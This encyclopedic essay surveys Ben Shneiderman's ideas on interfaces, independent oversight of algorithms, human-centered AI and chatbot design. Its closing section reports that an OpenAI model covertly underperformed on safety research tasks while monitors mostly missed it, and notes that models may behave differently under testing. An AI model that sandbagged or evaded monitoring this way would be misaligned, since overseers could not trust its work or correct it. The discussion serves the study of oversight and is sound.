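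He would have lost, since Amazon said in February 2025 that more than 600 million devices had its Alexa voice assistant. Much of what people ask of these assistants, such as music while cooking or directions while driving, falls within his exceptions, and people still use their hands and eyes for most office work. His point about memory may help explain that pattern.

Shneiderman's forecast about written conversation was further off. In 1997 he noted that programs for querying databases in English had disappeared from the market, and he concluded that the social interface was not the future of computing. By October 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT, which answers in ordinary language and calls itself "I," had about 800 million weekly users. Maes had not predicted this either. She agreed with much of what Shneiderman said about speech and pointed out that most agents did not use natural language.

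The popularity of chatbots refutes Shneiderman's claim that users would reject such designs, but it doesn't show whether the designs deceive people or weaken their sense of responsibility.

Maes's largest forecast was that agents would give almost anyone the kind of support staff that only a privileged few had in 1997. For about two decades, recommendation was the part that spread most widely, in online shops and streaming services. Shneiderman had also expected collaborative filtering to become important. The rest took much longer, but AI agents can now take a short instruction and work on a program for hours. People use them alongside direct manipulation, and still tap, drag and swipe all day. Maes's most precise prediction, that the web browser would be almost everyone's only interface within a year, was wrong.

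Shneiderman's predictions about hardware were more accurate. He told Shook that by 2010 people would carry wireless computers half an inch thick, with a touchscreen and no keyboard. Apple released the iPad in 2010. It was half an inch thick and cost $499, though he had hoped for a price of $100.

### Oversight of algorithms

In 1997 Shneiderman was content to have adaptive algorithms work beneath the interface, out of the user's sight. By 2016 such algorithms were helping to decide who got a loan or a job, and the people affected often had no interface through which to adjust or undo anything. Good interface design could help a loan officer, but protecting the applicant required other measures.

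On November 29, 2016, he published an opinion article on the dangers of faulty, biased or malicious algorithms in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). His remedy was independent oversight, meaning review of a system by people outside the organization that builds or runs it. In a passage that ACM SIGAI's *ML Safety by Design* quotes, he called for "knowledgeable people who have powerful tools" and named three forms of oversight that governments and industry already used:

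- Planning oversight comes before a system goes into use. In a radio interview, Science Friday's *Can You Hold An Algorithm Accountable?* (2017), he compared it to a zoning board that reviews the plans for a house, followed by an inspector who checks the finished building.
- Continuous monitoring takes place while the system runs. His example in *Algorithmic Accountability* (2017), a lecture at the Alan Turing Institute in London, was the Federal Reserve, which supervises American banks.
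- Retrospective analysis follows a failure. The model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes in the United States.

The NTSB was also Shneiderman's model for a proposed National Algorithms Safety Board. He told Science Friday that Congress had been wise to make the NTSB independent and fund it separately, because it often has to investigate other government agencies. The NTSB publishes its findings and recommends changes, but it isn't a regulator. Shneiderman wanted the new board to investigate openly, possibly with the power to subpoena evidence, and left open how binding its recommendations should be. He acknowledged that reviewing algorithms in advance would come closer to regulation, and thought that investigating failures would be valuable even without such reviews.

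Aircraft carry flight data recorders that investigators can use after a crash, but in 2017 algorithms had no standard way of logging what they did. Shneiderman noted that there were also no tools for finding a pattern in a billion lines of such a log. French investigators could explain the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 because searchers recovered its recorders from the ocean floor two years later. They found that ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and the crew had then stalled the aircraft. Quartz's *A pioneering computer scientist wants algorithms to be regulated like cars, banks* instead attributed the crash to an autopilot failure. The investigators' finding also fits a remark Shneiderman had made in the Maes debate, that in an emergency people can do only what they have rehearsed.

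Shneiderman also wanted to change contract law. Most software contracts have a "hold harmless" clause, which shields the developer if the program fails. He argued that responsibility always lies with people, whether they write, sell or operate the software. His lawyer friends had told him that existing liability law was probably good enough once those clauses were gone. He expected insurers to help by pressing their customers to meet standards, as they had with building safety.

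Aviation is an attractive model for overseeing algorithms. According to *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, 2017 was the first year of the jet age in which nobody died in a commercial passenger jet crash. Accident investigators were only partly responsible, because regulators, manufacturers and airlines also changed what they did. A more basic weakness of the comparison is that harm from an algorithm can be much harder to notice than a plane crash. A biased hiring program may turn down thousands of people, each of whom sees one ordinary rejection, so an investigative board might never learn of the problem. Finding such cases would take continuous monitoring, which requires access to systems that appear to be working.

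Shneiderman himself became less certain about the board. On a 2019 panel, GeekWire reported, he said it might instead be a "SWAT team" of algorithm specialists who join other agencies' investigations. In *Do We Need a National Algorithms Safety Board?* (2023), he asked whether existing agencies, accounting firms or insurers could do the work.

Congress has not created the board. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress in 2026, would license private experts to check whether AI companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds, according to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026). This is independent oversight in Shneiderman's sense, but its focus is narrower than the decisions about loans, jobs and medical care that worried him.

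### The Stanford talk

On October 30, 2019, Shneiderman brought the two lines of work together in a talk at Stanford University titled "Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence." In the abstract, on Stanford HAI's event page (2019), he promised applications that are "comprehensible, predictable, and controllable," the same three adjectives he had used in the title of his paper for the first Maes debate. He rejected "humanoid robots as team partners" and added independent reviews of designs before use and of failures afterward. One of his examples was the Boeing 737 MAX, which regulators had grounded that March after two crashes.

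In the slides *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Shneiderman also sorted thinkers into rationalists, who believe that logic can perfect human affairs, and empiricists, who keep correcting their beliefs through experience. He put AI with Aristotle and Descartes, and HCI with Leonardo and Galileo. The scheme suits the theorem provers of his student days better than the AI of 2019, which learned from data. He placed Ronald Fisher among the rationalists, although Fisher was a founder of the statistical design of experiments, on which Shneiderman had built his early career.

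Shneiderman contrasted two editions of his textbook to show how his own view had changed. In 1986 the aim was "balancing automation & human control," as if a designer had to give up some of one to get more of the other. By 2016 it was "ensuring human control while increasing automation." At Stanford he drew control and automation as separate axes, so that a design could be high on both.

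## Human-centered AI and his position on autonomous machines since 2020

In February 2020, four months after the Stanford talk, Shneiderman posted a draft paper that worked out the talk's two axes in detail. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence: Reliable, Safe & Trustworthy* set out human-centered AI (HCAI), his program for AI that combines high automation with high human control and enhances people's abilities instead of replacing people.

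### Two axes in place of one scale

The paper starts from a scale that Shneiderman wanted designers to give up. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published it in 1978, and it ranks ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It lists all the options.
3. It cuts the list to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It acts on its recommendation once the person agrees.
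6. It acts unless the person objects within a set time.
7. It acts first and always reports afterward.
8. It acts and reports only when the person asks.
9. It acts and reports only when it chooses to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

Shneiderman called the scale "mind-limiting" because designers using it must pick a point on one line, where more automation always means less human control. The engineering society SAE used the same pattern for its levels of self-driving cars, which run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full autonomy). Sheridan himself said in 2000 that people had taken the ten levels more seriously than he expected.

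Shneiderman's two axes produce four kinds of design:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Piano, bicycle | Digital camera, elevator |
| **Low human control** | Land mine, mousetrap | Airbag, pacemaker |

A land mine is a simple device that nobody controls once it is in the ground. A pianist has full control and wants to keep it, because the pleasure lies in getting better at playing. An airbag has to inflate before the driver can react, so people can control it only by designing and testing it carefully beforehand and monitoring how airbags perform in use. A phone camera sets the aperture and focus and corrects for shaking hands, while the user frames and previews the picture. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can refocus by touching the person's face on the screen.

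Shneiderman thought designers should often, but not always, aim for the camera's quadrant. He used pumps for pain medicine to show that one kind of product could fall into any of the four quadrants. A plain drip delivers a fixed amount of morphine, with little automation and no control for the patient. A machine that chooses the dose from body sensor readings adds automation, but the sensors can't measure how much pain the patient feels. A pump with a trigger gives the patient control, but it locks for six to ten minutes between doses and caps the total to prevent an overdose. His preferred design keeps the trigger and the limits, uses machine learning to choose a suitable dose, and explains the limits to the patient. It also links hundreds of pumps to a hospital control center, where staff watch for failures.

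A weakness of the camera example is that it scores high on both axes because the camera and the photographer do different jobs. For exposure alone, the old trade-off remains, because either the camera or the photographer sets it. Shneiderman's framework doesn't refute Sheridan and Verplank's scale, since their scale describes a single decision and his axes describe a whole product. But it does show that a designer can automate some decisions in a product and leave the others to the user. Shneiderman later divided work this way himself. In HCI International's *On the occasion of the 100th Note on "Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence"* (2023), he describes an essay that split tasks into subtasks, to separate those that AI can do reliably from those that users want to control.

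### Too much automation and too much control

The 2020 paper marks a danger zone at the far end of each axis. Shneiderman's main example of excessive automation was the Boeing 737 MAX. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the plane was pitched up too steeply, and it kept doing so when that sensor failed. According to Shneiderman, the designers believed the system could not fail, so the manual did not mention it and pilots did not learn how to override it. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people.

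The second crash complicates this account because it shows that an override gives people control only if they can use it in the time they have. By then Boeing had warned airlines about the problem, and the Ethiopian Airlines crew did switch off the motor that moved the stabilizer on the tail. But at the speed they were flying, they could not move the stabilizer by hand.

Excessive human control means that a design lets people make deadly mistakes. Shneiderman treated the resulting accidents as failures of design, and his remedy was the interlock, a device that blocks an action under set conditions. A car can refuse to start if the driver fails a breath test, and a jet's reverse thrusters work only once the landing gear registers the plane's weight. But every interlock takes some control away from the user, and the paper gives no rule for deciding when a person has too much control.

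### The 2022 book

Oxford University Press published Shneiderman's book *Human-Centered AI* in February 2022. According to HFES's *Book Review*, from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, each of its five parts ends with a "skeptic's corner" that takes up objections. On his page about the book, Shneiderman separates two goals of AI research, imitating human behavior and building useful applications. He considers both valuable, but thinks designers go wrong when they carry the first into the second and make products that resemble people. He offered four other models for products. The examples here come from a 2024 lecture, as recorded in PSW Science's *The 2,499th Meeting of the Society* (2024):

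- **Supertools** extend what a person can do. A navigation app works out several routes, and the driver picks one.
- **Tele-operated devices** let people act at a distance or on a very small scale, as with the Mars rovers and the da Vinci surgical robot.
- **Active appliances**, such as dishwashers and robot vacuum cleaners, do a household job with sensors and timers after the user has chosen the settings.
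- **Control centers** let a few people supervise a large system, such as air traffic or the patients in a hospital.

These models replace the idea of AI as a teammate. Shneiderman argues that computers differ so much from people that making them imitate colleagues wastes what they do best. Mica Endsley, an expert on how people work with automation, debated this with him by email. In the excerpts that HCI International published, she agreed that current AI had none of the qualities of a teammate, but asked whether future AI might, and what abilities it would need. Shneiderman's objection would apply even to very capable machines, because it rests on the difference between people and computers.

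The book also contains fifteen recommendations for governing AI, which Shneiderman had first published in a 2020 article. They apply at three levels:

| Level | Aim | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Software team | Reliable systems | Audit trails; sound engineering workflows; verification and validation testing; bias testing; explainable user interfaces |
| Company | A culture of safety | Commitment from leaders; hiring and training for safety; reporting of failures and near misses; internal review boards; alignment with industry standards |
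| Outside oversight | Trustworthy certification | Government regulation; audits by accounting firms; insurance against failures; design principles from civil society groups; standards from professional bodies |

Most of these are established practices in other industries. Shneiderman's contribution was to collect them and assign each to someone who could carry it out. The third level extends his 2016 proposals but relies less on a single public agency. A drawback is that auditors depend on the companies that pay them. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts for years before Enron collapsed in 2001.

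### AGI and extinction

Shneiderman has said little about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. His firmest statement predates ChatGPT. In *Human-Centered AI*, an essay with the same title as the book, Shneiderman (2021) denied that machines acting on their own could surpass or replace "any meaningful notion of human intelligence, creativity, and responsibility." This is a claim about both ability and responsibility. AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, so the claim about ability is much harder to defend. The claim about responsibility doesn't depend on it, because even if a machine outperformed every mathematician, people would still have to answer for how they used it.

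In his 2023 history of his mailing list, published by HCI International, Shneiderman called ChatGPT "impressive as a supertool" but wanted stronger protection against fabrications and abusive language. He "sided with those who sought to pause dissemination, while continuing development." This is almost the reverse of the main demand in the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter also called for outside audits and liability for harm, which Shneiderman had long supported. He does not mention the letter in the history, but he praises a paper, *How AI Fails Us*, for contrasting dreams of AGI, which the paper calls "poorly defined," with AI as it exists.

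That November, Shneiderman welcomed President Biden's executive order on AI because it moved the discussion away from "long-term worries and vague threats" and toward fixing present problems. The order gave federal agencies more than 90 tasks, most with deadlines of 60 to 180 days. He contrasted it with the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries had just signed at a summit on AI safety in Britain. He thought the declaration repeated good intentions without stating who would do what by when, and he noted that it avoided "AI 'extinction' rhetoric." He acknowledged that both approaches might be necessary. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

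Shneiderman gave his most direct answer on extinction at the 2024 lecture, when an audience member called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons and asked when it would start to destroy humanity. According to the minutes from PSW Science, he disagreed and said the real threats were people who misuse AI, biased training data, and flawed software. He preferred to work on designs that would do some good. Flawed software might include systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, but it is unclear from the minutes whether he meant that.

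In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Kashmir Hill of the *New York Times* interviewed Shneiderman that year, and the remarks she published were about chatbots and product design, not superintelligence. He does not estimate the risk of extinction in any of these statements, or explain how people would stay in control of a system more capable than they are.

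### Chatbots that say "I"

Shneiderman has been far more specific about how chatbots present themselves. In 2023 ChatGPT declined a request with a first-person apology. In *On AI Anthropomorphism*, an email exchange with IBM researcher Michael Muller, Shneiderman instead proposed a message stating that OpenAI had designed GPT-4 not to respond to such requests, which would "clarify responsibility." Hill (2025), in *Why Do A.I. Chatbots Use 'I'?*, reports that ChatGPT told her children its favorite food was pizza and that Shneiderman called this sort of thing entertaining, "but it's a deceit." He described the wish to make machines seem human as a "zombie idea," a remark FlowingData also quotes.

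Amanda Askell, who leads work on the character of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, disagreed. She told Hill that a chatbot built to be more like a tool might not object to a bad idea or a dangerous request, because tools have no judgment or ethics. "Your spanner's never like, 'This shouldn't be built,'" she said. Shneiderman's message shows that a chatbot can refuse without the word "I," but it only partly addresses Askell's argument, because a company can't write a rule in advance for every request that a chatbot ought to question.

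By 2026 the dispute had returned to the word "agent", which Shneiderman had argued over with Maes. In *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2026) told Chirag Shah, a researcher on search systems, that only people have goals and intentions, and that the term had encouraged people to think of computers as human. Shah agreed that AI is a tool but thought the description understated the stakes, because a hammer doesn't change what its users believe they know or weaken their motivation to learn.

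In a keynote that March, Shneiderman proposed putting a panel of buttons, menus and sliders next to ChatGPT's prompt. Users would still type requests in ordinary language, but they could use the panel to set goals, tone and format. He pointed out that ChatGPT had 25 built-in styles that most users didn't know about. The design applies direct manipulation to a language model by keeping the choices visible and easy to reverse. It would help with a single answer but give less control over an agent that takes hundreds of steps before reporting back. Shneiderman presented no user test of the proposal. Shah suggested a competition to build a search interface that people find useful and that measurably helps them learn more than a blank prompt window does.

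The same note reports a finding by Myra Cheng and colleagues that people who received flattering answers from AI about their conflicts became surer they were right and less willing to apologize. Shneiderman was particularly interested in this loss of responsibility. The experiments concerned flattery, though, and a chatbot could flatter its users without referring to itself as "I."

### What "human-centered" covers

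The term HCAI spread quickly. By Shneiderman's count in HCI International, Google Scholar had 12 results for it in 2017 and 1,524 in 2022, although in February 2022 a Wikipedia administrator removed his article on the subject as "not really notable yet." Its meaning also became more varied. Guest (2026), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, collects uses of the term that range from protecting human skills and rights to measuring machines against human performance. *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?* (2025) developed a separate framework to define "human-centered" and sought the views of AI practitioners.

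Guest's main objection is that "human-centered" can't distinguish good AI from bad. Guest defines AI as any relationship in which a device appears to do some of people's mental work, so all AI involves human thought. Guest asks whether a device enhances people's thinking, harmlessly replaces some of it, or displaces it and leaves them less skilled. A calculator enhances the work of an adult who can add, but it may keep a child from learning to add. The buttons and the automation are the same in both cases, so Shneiderman's two axes would not distinguish them. In 2020, Shneiderman listed the loss of skills as a difficult open question.

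Shneiderman's framework is more precise than the label "human-centered AI," but it has no units of measurement. He called in 2020 for objective measures of control and autonomy, and without them people place the same product differently. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) rates a word processor with a spell-checker low on both axes, while Shneiderman presents spelling correction as a supertool. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) relabels the automation axis "autonomy," which makes the top right quadrant harder to understand. A camera can do a lot automatically under its owner's control, but to the extent that a system acts on its own judgment, no one controls it.

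Shneiderman's own placements are also hard to reconcile. He rates elevators high on human control, although the rider only chooses a floor. In 2020 he judged that self-driving cars had too little human control, even though a passenger in one of Waymo's driverless taxis chooses a destination and can ask the car to pull over. He could reply that an elevator runs in a closed shaft, where its rider has nothing else to decide. But then the elevator's safety comes mostly from its predictable surroundings and good engineering rather than from the rider's control.

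### Whether people and AI do better together

In his 2020 paper, Shneiderman predicted that combining high human control with high automation would dramatically increase human performance. The best test of a related claim is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), in which Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, as Shneiderman would expect, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

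The result of combining people and AI depended on which was better at the task alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. People who were better at the task seem to have been better at judging when to trust the AI. Combinations also tended to do worse at making decisions than at creating something, such as a text or an image.

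These experiments test HCAI only indirectly. In most of them, the AI gave advice and the person made the final decision, which is close to level 4 of the scale that Shneiderman rejected. Very few divided a task into parts, as a camera does. Still, they are evidence against assuming that adding human control improves results, and the problem grows as AI improves, because it will more often outperform the person. Human control may then reduce accuracy. People might accept that loss so that someone remains responsible for a medical or legal decision, but this is a different argument from the one about performance.

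### Oversight of capable systems

Shneiderman's approach depends on people being able to see what a system is doing. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that its monitors had mostly missed this. An audit trail records what a system did, but it may not show investigators that the system could have done better. Shneiderman's other safeguards, such as testing before release and outside reviews, are therefore more important for such systems, but they face the same difficulty if a model behaves differently during testing.

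Outside review of AI companies became closer in late 2026. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Shneiderman had used bank supervision as his example of continuous monitoring in 2017. The comparison is obvious, though, and nothing indicates that either company took it from him.

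Both arrangements meet his basic definition of independent oversight, since the reviewers work for other organizations and can publish their findings. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays, and each of its assessors works within an agreed scope. Bank examiners and crash investigators have stronger powers, because the law gives them access without a company's consent. METR and the other reviewers have access by invitation, so they fall short of the safety board Shneiderman proposed.
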